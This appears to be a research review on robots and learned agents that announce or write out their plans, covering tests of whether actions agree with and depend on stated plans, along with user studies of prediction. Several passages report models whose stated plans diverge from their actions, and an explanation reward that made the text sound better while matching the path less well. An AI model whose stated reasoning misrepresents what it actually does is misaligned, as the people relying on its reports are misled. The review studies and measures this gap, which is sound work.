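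The language model can also express far more than IBE, which could report only a position on a scale from left to right. CoRI's sentences mentioned zigzag paths, increasing pressure and what the person should do.

An instructor's own usage is harder for a pretrained model to match. If someone says "left" only for large movements, IBE's averages will reflect that habit, while a language model will use the word as most people do. CoRI applies its rule about the person's left to everybody, including a carer who stands behind the robot and thinks of the robot's left. A program could add some of the instructor's past phrases and the movements that followed to the prompt. That would bring back goal mismatch, because the agent may have gone right after hearing "go left". Manifestor could help by selecting examples in which the movement probably suited the instructor.

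The two approaches also fail differently. If the rocket swings left and returns within 60 steps, IBE announces a straight fall. The announcement is too coarse, but in the same way every time, so people who work with the agent can learn what it leaves out. A language model might describe the swing correctly in one descent and wrongly predict a smooth landing in the next. Both sentences would sound equally detailed and confident, so a listener would have no reason to doubt the false one until the rocket moved.

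A developer can limit this risk by checking each sentence against the forecast before anyone hears it. For the lander, a few lines of code could confirm that the simulated path goes left when the announcement contains "left". But the code can check only words that someone has defined in terms of the state, so the developer would have to write part of the vocabulary by hand.

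## If an agent states its plan first, does it then follow it?

A separate language model that describes an agent can misread it. Some newer agents write their own plan before they act, so the same system produces both the words and the motion. If people nearby could read or hear the plan, it would serve as an announcement.

In 2023, Hu and Clune proposed Thought Cloning, a method that trains an agent to state a thought in words and act on it. In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain-of-thought for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and output robot commands. A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer. In this case, the text includes a plan, the current step, the next movement and the positions of objects, and the model writes it before it outputs commands.

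### Where the text comes from

A model needs example plans to learn to write its own, but most recordings of robots at work come with only one instruction for the whole task. Developers therefore add the plans afterwards, often automatically.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a collection of nearly 980,000 recordings labelled in this way, about 2,600 hours in total. A vision-language model looks at images from each recording and writes the goal, the steps and the reasons for them. A much simpler program describes the movement. It compares the gripper's position at each moment with its position *K* frames later:

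Δp = p<sub>t+K</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>

If the gripper moves further than a set threshold in some direction, the program turns that movement into a phrase. It treats rotation, opening and closing similarly. One result might be "move left 9 cm, move down 3 cm, keep gripper open". The threshold keeps the program from describing every tiny movement.

Here, developers chose the words, units and thresholds, so the movement phrases are a predefined vocabulary, even though a neural network later learns to generate them. Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE) also subtracts one state from another, but it learns from an instructor which phrase fits which change.

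Describing its movement before acting helped the robot more than stating its goal did. On a simulated benchmark, a model that wrote no text succeeded 19.0% of the time. Movement descriptions added 4.1 percentage points, while goal statements alone lowered success by 1.2 points. Using every kind of text together added 8.2 points.

In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the labels came from Gemini, Google's vision-language model, which watched videos of demonstrations and divided each into steps. It wrote a sentence for each step, such as one about picking up a can of soup, and the researchers checked the results. They fixed the format of the text but not the list of sentences. They then trained the robot's model with a weighted sum of two losses:

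L = λ<sub>text</sub>L<sub>text</sub> + λ<sub>act</sub>L<sub>act</sub>

The text loss is low when the model gives the labelled sentence a high probability, and the action loss is low when it reproduces the recorded actions that go with that sentence. Neither loss compares the model's own sentence with its own actions, so the model can learn to write good plans without learning to carry them out. On familiar tasks, Wu, Li and colleagues found that most failures came from the actions, and in one set of tests the written plans were always correct. In one example, the robot planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese.

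*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model to reason in words as it guides a robot that pushes blocks around a table. The model writes its reasoning freely and ends with a short instruction, such as "move the red block left". A separate policy, which the training leaves unchanged, turns the instruction into commands for the robot.

The model first imitates reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash. It then practises on recorded situations for which it receives only the expert's instruction. It writes its own reasoning and instruction, and another model rewards it if its instruction means the same as the expert's. The trained model did better on both familiar and new tasks than one that had only imitated instructions.

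The final instruction would be a natural announcement, since the robot's policy receives it as input. But the reward compares one instruction with another, and the robot doesn't move during this stage of training, so the reward stays the same even if the policy misunderstands "left". Before training, the language model sometimes wrongly assumed that the robot had carried out the previous instruction.

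### Agreement and dependence

Researchers can test whether an agent follows its written plan in two ways. To test agreement, they can compare the text with the motion, for example by checking whether a lander that writes "fall to the left" then falls to the left. To test whether the motion depends on the text, they can edit the text before the agent acts and check whether the motion changes accordingly.

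An agent's actions can agree with its stated plan without depending on it. For example, two landers might both write "fall to the left" when the pad is on their left, and both then move left, even though one steers by its text while the other steers by the pad's location and ignores what it wrote.

| Situation | Lander that steers by its text | Lander that steers by the pad |
|---|---|---|
| The pad is on the left and the text is "fall to the left" | Falls left | Falls left |
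| A researcher changes the text to "fall to the right" | Falls right | Falls left |

Nobody could tell these landers apart by watching ordinary descents. In the lander that steers by the pad, the pad's location determines both the words and the motion, so they match even though neither influences the other. They might not match in an unfamiliar situation, because the part of the network that writes the text could use the wrong location for the pad while the part that fires the engines uses the right one.

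Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make this point formally for self-driving cars. Their model describes the scene, gives a justification, names a decision and then plans a path. They check five pairs for consistency, giving each pair a score *R* of 1 or 0, and multiply the scores:

F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

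F is 1 only if all five pairs are consistent. If the checks are perfect, a model that plans its path entirely through its text will provably always score 1. But a score of 1 doesn't prove that the model planned this way, because it can write a perfectly consistent text and still compute its path without using that text.

An agent's actions can also depend on its stated plan without agreeing with it. A robot may reach towards the shelf because it wrote "pick up the soup" and still pick up the cheese. A bystander mainly needs the actions to agree with the plan, whether or not the plan caused them. Someone who wants to change the robot's behaviour by correcting its plan also needs the actions to depend on the plan.

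Some mismatches between plan and action are also more serious than others. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure how a robot's gripper moves after the robot writes that it will grasp or release something. They count the robot as following its text if the fingers move more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction, and as contradicting it if they move that far in the opposite direction. Any smaller movement counts as no change. A robot that closes its fingers after announcing a release is more dangerous to a person reaching towards the gripper than one that does nothing.

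### Rewarding agreement

Developers can train a model for agreement between its stated plan and its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. People and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the recorded drives used to train it. The labels could use only 15 driving decisions, including yielding, changing lanes and turning, but the reasons could be anything relevant that was visible in the two seconds before the decision. The model's statements about what it will do therefore come from a predefined set.

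After imitating these examples, the model sometimes planned a path that didn't match what it wrote. At a stop sign, for instance, it wrote that it would stop and then continue, but its planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement between its text and its planned path. A program converts the path into basic motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and uses rules to extract the intended behaviour from the text. The model receives 1 point if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rules can't interpret the text. Another model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one.

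| Training | Explanation grade | Agreement score | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for the explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for the explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for the explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation improved the text but made it match the path less well. A person who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it was getting better at announcing what it would do. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the path corrected this and also made the path more accurate.

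These results come from a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. If the agreement score averages the same matches that earned the reward, about one plan in seven still failed the check after training. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to use words that the rules recognise.

This method needs most of its computation during training, when the model makes several attempts at each example and other programs grade them, so NVIDIA used only a selected part of its data. The agreement reward adds no delay once the car is on the road, but writing the text does. Writing about 40 tokens (short pieces of text) takes 70 milliseconds, which raises the total time for each decision from 29 to 99 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about a metre in that extra time.

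Rewarding a model when its text and actions agree doesn't teach it to use the text, since the lander that steers by the pad would also earn the full reward. Foutter and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in NVIDIA's family of models by having an annotator compare 200 examples from before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the text and path are only loosely connected, although the researchers didn't edit the text to see whether the path changed.

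They responded by training a critic that rewards consistency at every step from the scene to the path. They report that this improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over existing training for agreement and by 18% over training for path accuracy alone. They also edited images to create rare situations, and the new model responded to the changes 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model.

Editing the scene can test whether a model's stated reason affects its action, but not whether the model uses its own text. Suppose the model changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If someone removes the tree from the image, the model should drive straight on. A model that ignores its text could do the same, as long as it sees that the tree has gone. Both of the imaginary landers would likewise change course if the pad moved, so telling them apart requires changing the text and nothing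 else.

### Editing the text

Karnik and colleagues made such changes to two models. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. Its written plan was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with a correct statement about stopping for the arrow, the model planned to brake. The average distance between the correct path and the best of the model's six planned paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

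DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, wrote that it was holding a package of cream cheese when the gripper was still approaching the package. Correcting this statement, by contrast, hardly changed the arm's next movements.

The researchers also tested the models on a larger scale, using a separate network that estimates, as the model writes, whether the text will be correct. When an error seems likely, the network steers the model towards better wording. The network changes only the text, so any change in behaviour must come from the text.

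With Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct explanations from 75.9% to 90.0%. It reduced the collision rate by 30.4% in the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives. With DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the arm was holding something and from 68.8% to 85.9% for what to do next, but the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed.

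The result for DeepThinkVLA doesn't prove that it ignores its text. The arm may already have been making the right movement despite the wrong statement, so correcting the statement would have changed nothing. A more informative test replaces the text with a plan that calls for a different movement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, an earlier study that Karnik and colleagues cite, corrupted DeepThinkVLA's text. The arm's actions were sensitive to the names of objects but not to spatial words or the order of the steps. If DeepThinkVLA announced that it would move a bowl to the left, the word "bowl" would probably influence its movement, but "left" might not.

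Chance can also make the effect of an edit look larger than it is. Many of these models generate a movement from random noise, so the same text can produce slightly different movements. For robots whose plans are points in space, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) compares the change after an edit with the change from generating the movement again with new noise. If new noise alone typically shifts the gripper by 2 centimetres, a 2-centimetre shift after an edit is little evidence that the edit had an effect. The same comparison would also suit plans in words.

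It also measures how much the plan helps, by erasing it and calculating the difference in success rate:

U = SR(with the plan) − SR(with the plan erased)

If a robot succeeds 80% of the time with its plan and 79% without it, the plan helps very little, even if it always matches the motion. Comparing success rates is not enough alone, and neither is measuring how the robot reacts when its plan is edited. A robot could react strongly to every edit and still do its task equally well without a plan.

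### When text gets in the way

If an agent depends on its text, mistakes in the text cause mistakes in its movements. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought*, a model that wrote text before its commands got worse when the researchers added more labelled recordings. With recordings from four collections, its success rate on familiar tasks fell by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to errors in the text carrying over into the commands.

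Their final model learns from the text but normally writes none when it acts. Training randomly leaves out the text so that the model learns to work without it. On a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 86.9% of the time, while a version trained without this kind of text succeeded 70.8% of the time. On real robots, it succeeded in 55% of attempts across 20 tasks, with five attempts per task, while the older embodied chain-of-thought model succeeded in 24%. These two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from leaving out the text.

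With this design, the agent no longer tells people nearby what it is about to do. A developer could turn the text back on, but a model that has learned to act without its text may not do what the text says.

Wu, Qu and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning during the task improves their block-pushing robot's performance on new tasks more than using the reasoning only in training. The policy that moves the robot needs the written instruction for its directions, so the text is harder to bypass than in a model that sees the scene and can produce commands directly.

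### Checking the motion before the robot moves

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check its actions against its plan while it works. In *Do What You Say*, the robot's model writes the next step of its plan and then proposes ten sequences of actions. A simulator predicts the result of each one. GPT-4o, another vision-language model, receives the plan, a picture from the start of the task and one of the predicted result, and decides whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

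With these checks, the robot succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. Checking ten sequences instead of using just one raised success by 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. The advantage was clearest when the researchers changed the camera angle and background, where success fell to 45% but was still more than 17% ahead of the next-best method. Each task had 50 simulated trials.

The decision took 347 milliseconds with ten sequences, mostly spent waiting for GPT-4o. The method also needs a way to simulate each sequence. The researchers ran copies of the simulated world itself. Like the lander's physics engine, these copies would not be available to a real robot. The check can't help if none of the ten sequences does what the plan describes. Wu, Li and colleagues also note that GPT-4o can misjudge small contacts or partly hidden objects.

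GPT-4o is shown only the beginning and end of a movement, so a movement through the space where someone is standing would still pass the check if the soup ended up in the basket. The path may matter more than the result to a person who relies on an announcement.

Correcting the text while the model writes it can be even slower. With the network that Karnik and colleagues built, Alpamayo 1.5 took about 2.3 seconds for each decision, and DeepThinkVLA took 4.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 30 metres in 2.3 seconds. If a driving model plans its whole path in advance, the rules that NVIDIA used in training could compare the text with that path before the car follows it. This would take less computation, since it needs no simulator or second language model.

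### Words that come from the motion

*Do What You Say* and IBE both simulate the policy before the agent moves. *Do What You Say* starts with a sentence and searches for a movement that fits it, whereas IBE searches for a phrase that fits the movement the policy is going to make.

IBE would fail the dependence test, because changing "fall to the left" to "fall to the right" on the screen would not affect the rocket. This is harmless, since IBE's words depend on the motion. To test this, a researcher would change the policy and check that the announcement changed too.

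Unlike IBE's forecast, a written plan can include reasons, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, and steps that lie minutes ahead.

However, errors are easier to trace in IBE. If an announcement is false, either the predictor forecast the wrong movement or the grounding linked the right forecast to the wrong phrase. An engineer can tell which by comparing the forecast with where the rocket went. When an agent's written plan and its motion disagree, the record doesn't show whether the agent ignored the plan or tried to follow it and failed. To find out, the engineer would have to run the agent again from the same situation with a different plan.

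## Do announcements help people predict what the agent will do?

An announcement can describe the agent's next movement correctly and still mislead the reader. Someone who reads "fall to the left" has to guess how far, and may expect a much longer drift than the one that follows. Researchers can measure this by asking people what they expect the agent to do and comparing their answers with what it actually does.

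### Nine students and 20 landings

Fukuchi and colleagues did this for Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE), which announces the lander's coming movement as a point on a scale from left to right. Their participants were nine male students who had never played the game, of whom five saw the announcements and four did not.

The researchers recorded the better of their two agents and made clips of the last 80 frames of 20 descents. They flattened the ground and removed the flags to hide the location of the landing pad. The students watched the first 20 frames of each clip, guessed where the rocket would land, and then watched the rest. IBE's horizon was 60 steps, so the announcement on the 20th frame covered exactly the 60 frames the students had not yet seen.

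The two groups' guesses differed significantly in only two of the descents. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line for 20 frames and then swung far to the right. The announcements already pointed firmly to the right during those frames, and the students who saw them guessed more accurately than the others, who saw only the straight fall.

The other descent was the gentle leftward drift for which IBE's uneven clusters produced announcements close to zero. Students who saw these announcements did worse at predicting the agent's behavior than students who saw none. The forecast came from the game's own physics engine, so it was probably right, and the problem was probably the wording.

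These two cases suggest that an announcement helps most when the motion so far is misleading. If people can already see where the rocket is heading, even a perfect announcement adds little, and a vague one may lead them to abandon a good guess.

Statistically, though, the results are weak. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive about once in 20 attempts. If the researchers tested all 20 descents and the tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant differences about 26% of the time:

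1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.26

This is only a rough guide, because the same nine people made every guess, so the tests were not fully independent. But chance findings favour either group equally often, and here one finding favoured each group. Fukuchi and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of tests, and they give no average error across all 20 descents.

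The groups were also too small to reveal a moderate benefit. With groups of five and four people, a difference is significant on a standard t-test only if it is larger than about 1.6 standard deviations. The announcements could have helped a little in most of the other 18 descents without the test detecting it. Fukuchi and colleagues claim only a "partial contribution" to people's understanding.

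### A larger test with Manifestor

The study of Manifestor, IBE's successor, had nearly ten times as many participants. 福地 recruited 100 people aged 21 to 67 through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and paid them 120 yen each. Before the task, he gave them a four-question quiz on the instructions and excluded the 14 who failed, which left 86 people in four groups.

All participants watched the same 20 rocket descents in random order. Each video stopped partway, and the participant chose the numbered mark on the ground nearest to where they thought the rocket would land within the next five seconds, or 100 frames. Three groups also saw bars showing how probable each of the three phrases was. The bars came from Manifestor, from a reference that had learned its words without a goal mismatch, or from a version that had learned them by wrongly assuming the instructor shared the agent's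 goal. The fourth group saw no announcement.

The marks were 0.2 units apart, which gives a sense of how large the errors were.

| Announcement | People | Mean error | Error in mark spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestor | 18 | 0.172 | 0.86 |
| Reference without a mismatch | 20 | 0.176 | 0.88 |
| None | 26 | 0.260 | 1.30 |
| Words learned while ignoring the mismatch | 22 | 0.346 | 1.73 |

With Manifestor's announcements, people's average error was about a third smaller than with none. The difference was 0.088 units, a little less than half the distance between two marks. If 福地 measured errors in the game's own coordinates, in which the screen is two units wide, guesses were on average about 4% of the screen's width closer to the landing place. Some error was unavoidable because the rocket could land between marks. If landings were spread evenly, someone who always chose the nearest mark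 would still be off by 0.05 units on average.

The misleading words increased the average error by 0.086 units, almost exactly as much as Manifestor's words reduced it. Participants evidently relied on the bars even when the bars were wrong, so a developer may do better to leave the announcements out when unsure whether an agent has learned its words correctly.

福地 also reports effect sizes as *r*, which is 0 when two groups' answers do not differ and grows as the difference increases. *r* was 0.25 between the Manifestor group and the group without announcements. Roughly, if someone picked one answer at random from each group, the Manifestor answer would be more accurate about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the announcements made no difference. The effect is modest, and many people without announcements guessed more accurately than people with them.

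*r* was 0.22 between the reference and no announcement, 0.16 between no announcement and the misleading words, and 0.37 between Manifestor and the misleading words. Manifestor and the reference did not differ significantly (*r* = 0.06). This does not prove that they work equally well, but their average errors were only 0.004 units apart.

None of the groups saw announcements generated by a simple hand-written rule. The study therefore gives good reason to show people a forecast in words, but no good reason to prefer learned words to words written by a developer.

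### Twenty answers from each person

Each participant gave 20 answers, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Someone who misunderstands the bars, for instance, will probably misread them in every video. Twenty answers from one person are therefore weaker evidence than one answer each from 20 people, and a statistical test has to allow for this.

福地 doesn't describe any such allowance, and his figures suggest that he made none. With 48 people in total across the two groups, an *r* of 0.16 would give a p-value of about 0.27, which is far from significant. He reports a p-value below 0.001, which is consistent with a test that treated the groups' 960 answers as independent.

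A standard formula shows how much this could matter. When each person gives *m* answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per person, a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers makes the variance 2.9 times as large, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it 6.7 times as large. The thesis does not give the correlation. At either value, the difference between Manifestor and no announcement would remain significant after correcting for the six comparisons between four groups. The harm done by the misleading words is less certain, because it would remain significant at 0.1 but not at 0.3.

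Everyone also saw the same 20 descents, so adding participants would not show whether Manifestor helps as much in other descents, such as those in which the agent fails badly. Researchers would need more videos and an analysis that accounts for differences between videos as well as between people.

### Predicting one move

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction with a different kind of agent and with text that explains the agent's current action. A language model writes this text from the decision path in a readable copy of the agent's policy. The study had 29 participants from a university and used the simulated search-and-rescue task.

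Participants watched an animation of an agent without knowing what strategy it followed, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the new method, from a language model that had seen recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, from a template that put the decision path into words, or from a human expert.

People predicted the agent's actions significantly better with the new method than with the alternatives. The odds ratios were 14.15 compared with recorded examples, 18.14 compared with the template and 4.01 compared with no explanation. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If people were right half the time with one of the alternatives, an odds ratio of 4 would mean they were right about 80% of the time with the new method, and a ratio of 14 would mean about 93%.

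The main text and the appendix assign these ratios to different comparisons. The ratio for the advantage over no explanation is 4.01 in the main text but 14.15 in the appendix. All three advantages are large and significant in both versions, but readers cannot tell how much the explanations helped compared with having none.

People always made their first prediction without an explanation, so they also had longer to think before the second. The extra time could explain some of the improvement over no explanation, but not the advantage over the other explanations, which people also read before predicting again.

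People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the new method's explanations and the expert's, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison depends on the 16 cases in which a person was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant.

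The study shows that a language model's explanation can help people predict what an agent will do, provided the model has good information about the policy. But the participants predicted only a single step on a grid, such as moving to the next room or clearing rubble, so it remains open whether such text would help people predict a continuous movement made up of many commands.

### Movements that reveal the goal

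An agent can also show people where it is going by the way it moves, which roboticists call legible motion. 福地 describes a method by Dragan and colleagues, who modelled how an observer infers a robot's goal and then planned movements that would lead the observer to infer it correctly. People who watched these movements identified the goal sooner and more accurately.

Suppose an agent is heading for an apple that lies beside a pear. The shortest path runs straight towards both, so an observer learns which fruit is the goal only when the agent turns at the end. A legible path curves out on the apple's side from the start, which makes the pear an unlikely goal. A lander could similarly move towards the left-hand pad sooner than it needs to.

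In the fourth chapter of his thesis, 福地 adds the observer's field of view. If the observer can't see the pear, they have no reason to suspect that the agent wants it, and the curve just looks like a detour. His method chooses the action that makes the true goal most probable in the observer's mind:

a\* = arg max<sub>a</sub> P(d | o, a)

Here *d* is the agent's true goal, *o* is everything the agent has observed so far, and *P* is the agent's estimate of how strongly the observer would believe that *d* is the goal after seeing action *a*. The program rules out actions that the original policy would rarely choose. It also keeps the policy's usual action unless another would make the goal sufficiently clearer. Without these limits, the agent might take a very long route or never reach its goal.

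Twelve students watched videos of an agent taking three kinds of path: the shortest path, a legible path that ignored the observer's view, and a legible path that took it into account. They pressed one key if they thought the agent was going to the apple and another for the pear, and could press neither while unsure. The key presses showed how early they identified the goal and whether they were right.

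| Fruit the observer could see | Shortest path | Legible path, view ignored | Legible path, view considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Late | Early | Early |
| Only the goal | Early | Late | Early |
| Only the other fruit | Late | Late | Early |

When the observer could see only the other fruit, several students who watched the shortest path also chose the wrong goal about two seconds into the video. Both legible paths reduced these mistakes. In the other situations hardly anyone made a mistake, so the movements mostly affected how long people took to answer.

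福地 judged these results from graphs of the key presses, without a statistical test. Readers should be cautious, because when only the other fruit was visible, the students took longer to answer in one condition than in the other, even though the two legible paths were identical. 福地 suggests that the detours in other videos from the same condition had made them hesitant. With 12 people, the difference could also be due to chance.

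The method depends on a good model of the observer. In an earlier test, 11 students used a slider to show how probable they thought each goal was, and 福地 analysed the answers of nine. The correlation between the model's estimates and the students' was 0.90 when the agent went straight to its goal, but 0.46 when it seemed to head for one fruit and then passed it by. Some of the students may have stopped believing that the agent had a goal. A half-trained lander that wobbles could make observers doubt this too.

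With legible motion, nobody needs to learn a vocabulary, read a screen or hear a voice. But the agent may have to take a longer route, and the observer has to keep watching. Legible motion also shows what the agent intends, not what will happen, so it would mislead people about a lander that aims for the centre pad and drifts past it. 福地 proposes combining movement and language but has not tested whether this helps people more than either one alone.

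### Feeling able to predict

Wang and colleagues asked people how well they understood a robot, but did not test their predictions. Their system, CoRI, turns a robot arm's planned movement into spoken sentences. Sixteen people aged 18 to 49 each took part in 18 trials, which covered two movements for each of three tasks (washing, shaving and feeding). For each movement, the robot spoke CoRI's sentences in one trial, said only which body part it was moving towards in another, and said nothing in a third.

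After every trial, participants rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action" and "I understood what the robot was going to do". With CoRI, most ratings of these two statements were close to 7. They were significantly higher than with the simple sentences or silence. CoRI also did significantly better than the simple sentences on four statements about the communication itself, such as whether the robot had made clear what the person should do.

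These ratings are encouraging for a system that touches people, but participants didn't have to predict where the arm would go next. They also gave the ratings after the movement had finished, when it is easy to believe that one had predicted it. A confident but wrong sentence could raise a person's confidence as much as a correct one. In CoRI's towel example, the person who heard that the robot was returning to their left wrist might have felt quite sure that it would, even though the movement was going to end elsewhere.

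Each participant also experienced every movement three times, once with each kind of communication, so by the third time they could have remembered what the robot was going to do. Wang and colleagues varied the order between participants to avoid favouring one kind of communication, but familiarity may still have raised all the ratings.

The researchers could easily have measured prediction by stopping the arm after an announcement and asking the participant to point to where it would go next. The distance between the participant's guess and the arm's planned position would give an error like the one in the lander studies. Comparing that error with the participant's confidence would show whether people knew when they were likely to be wrong.

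In two other studies, people's opinions differed from their performance, which is a good reason to measure both. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of explanations and say which was more helpful, and 福地 asked his 12 students how easily they could tell where the agent was going.

| Comparison | Performance | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the decision path or from recorded examples | Much better predictions with the decision path | No significant preference |
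| Explanations from the decision path or from a human expert | No significant difference | Clear preference for the expert |
| Legible paths that consider or ignore the observer's view | Earlier answers in two of three situations when the path considered the view | No significant difference |

Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants said in interviews that an explanation based on recorded examples did not fit the agent's strategy. They still liked it as much as the accurate explanation, or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. A plausible explanation seems to satisfy people even when it describes the wrong behaviour. Developers can still use ratings to learn whether people find announcements clear or tiresome, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

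### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed, a kind of understanding that has little to do with its next movement. The agent had to make coffee in a small grid world from odd ingredients, including lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers trained agents in an unchanging world, then moved, blocked or removed something in it.

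Seventy people watched videos of four failures and saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of the surroundings the agent had expected. The images came from a reverse world model, a network that works backwards from an action to the situation in which the agent would have chosen it. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guesses would get both right about 6% of the time.

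| What the researchers changed | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The images made a large difference, and people did not take significantly longer with them. The overall percentages pool four answers from each person, which raises the same statistical problem as in the Manifestor study. But the differences are also significant in each of the four cases, where each person gave only one answer.

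This tested diagnosis, since the participants had already seen what the agent did. The generated image made their task similar to a spot-the-difference puzzle. Someone who notices that the stove has moved still doesn't know whether the agent will go to the stove's old position, wander or stand still.

The two kinds of understanding may well support each other. If people know which objects an agent depends on, they might foresee that it will go wrong when one is missing. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by stopping each video just before the agent went wrong and asking people what it would do next. Their results on finding causes don't show whether people could have predicted the agent's behavior.

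The participants who saw the images were also significantly more satisfied with the information they received, trusted the system more and found the task less demanding. Satisfaction and a lighter workload are useful because people may ignore announcements they find tiring. The higher trust is harder to interpret because all four agents had failed, and the survey measured how much people trusted the system but didn't test whether they knew when to trust it.

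To find out whether trust is justified, researchers have to see what people do when the information is wrong. The Manifestor study comes closest, because one group relied on badly learned words and had no way of knowing the words were wrong.

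## Do announcements make people safer?

Researchers often justify work on announcements on safety grounds. The abstract of *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives the usual argument that agents that learn their own policies can cause accidents by behaving unexpectedly, so people need to be able to predict them. 福地 makes a similar argument in his thesis, but neither work measured accidents.

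### Four links

An announcement can prevent an accident only if it is correct, the person understands it in time and responds suitably, and their response makes harm less likely than it would otherwise have been. A suitable response may be stepping back or staying put.

The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose 90% of announcements are right, people understand 80% of those in time, and they respond suitably to 75% of the ones they understand. Then only 54% of announcements lead to a suitable response, and many of those will come when nobody is in danger.

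The lander studies tested the first link in simulation and part of the second. Participants' guesses showed whether they understood the announcements, but the recordings paused while they answered, so they didn't have to understand quickly. They also couldn't influence the rocket. Fukuchi and colleagues and 福地 therefore assumed the last two links, as did Zhang and colleagues in their test of explanations written by a language model.

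The participants in the CoRI study were close enough for a real robot arm to touch them, but the arm did not follow a learned policy, and the study collected only ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study perceived safety, comfort or trust, and they also did not measure whether anyone avoided a collision.

### How much warning does a person need?

Suppose a robot starts to move at 1 metre per second just as it begins to speak. If the phrase takes 1.5 seconds to hear and the person takes another second to react, the robot has already covered

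1 m/s × (1.5 s + 1 s) = 2.5 m

before the person starts to move. Someone standing 2 metres away would get no useful warning, even if every word was correct.

If the robot finishes the phrase before it moves, it covers only 1 metre before the person reacts. If it waits another second, it has not moved by the time the person reacts. But a robot that makes 200 movements an hour and waits 2.5 seconds before each would spend more than eight minutes of that hour waiting.

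As a compromise, CoRI finishes only the first sentence before the arm moves, and starts each later movement halfway through its sentence. If a sentence lasted six seconds, the arm would move for three seconds before the sentence ended and for about four before the person reacted. In four seconds, the arm would travel about 12 centimetres at 3 centimetres per second, a speed from the towel task, and about 4 metres at 1 metre per second. People can react sooner if the sentence starts with the direction of the movement. Wang and colleagues used the same timing throughout, so they didn't test whether speaking earlier would have helped.

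The lander's 60-step forecast covers 1.2 seconds of game time, so a 1.5-second spoken phrase would end after the movement it described. The studies avoided this problem by showing the announcements on a screen. If a person needed 2.5 seconds to hear and react and another second to step aside, the forecast would have to cover at least 3.5 seconds, or 175 steps. A predictor that gets each step right 99% of the time would get all 175 right about 17% of the time, compared with 55% for 60 steps. 福地 also expects accuracy to limit how long a movement his method can announce.

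A light or a tone can warn people faster than a sentence can, but it carries less information, and people have to be looking towards a light to notice it.

### Correct signals that mislead

Experiments on automated vehicles can test the third link, because pedestrians have to decide when to cross. Some of these vehicles have external displays for communicating with people on the street. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied such displays in virtual reality with 45 participants aged 20 to 28.

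Each participant stood at the edge of a simulated road with two lanes of cars coming from the left at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars followed a script rather than a learned policy, and in every trial the cars in one lane yielded while those in the other did not. Some displays described what the car was doing, with words such as "Braking" or "Driving", while others gave the pedestrian an instruction, such as "Walk" or "Stop". The descriptions resemble a robot's announcement of its own movement, but the instructions leave the pedestrian less to work out.

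| Displays on the cars | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only, describing the car | 8.9 s |
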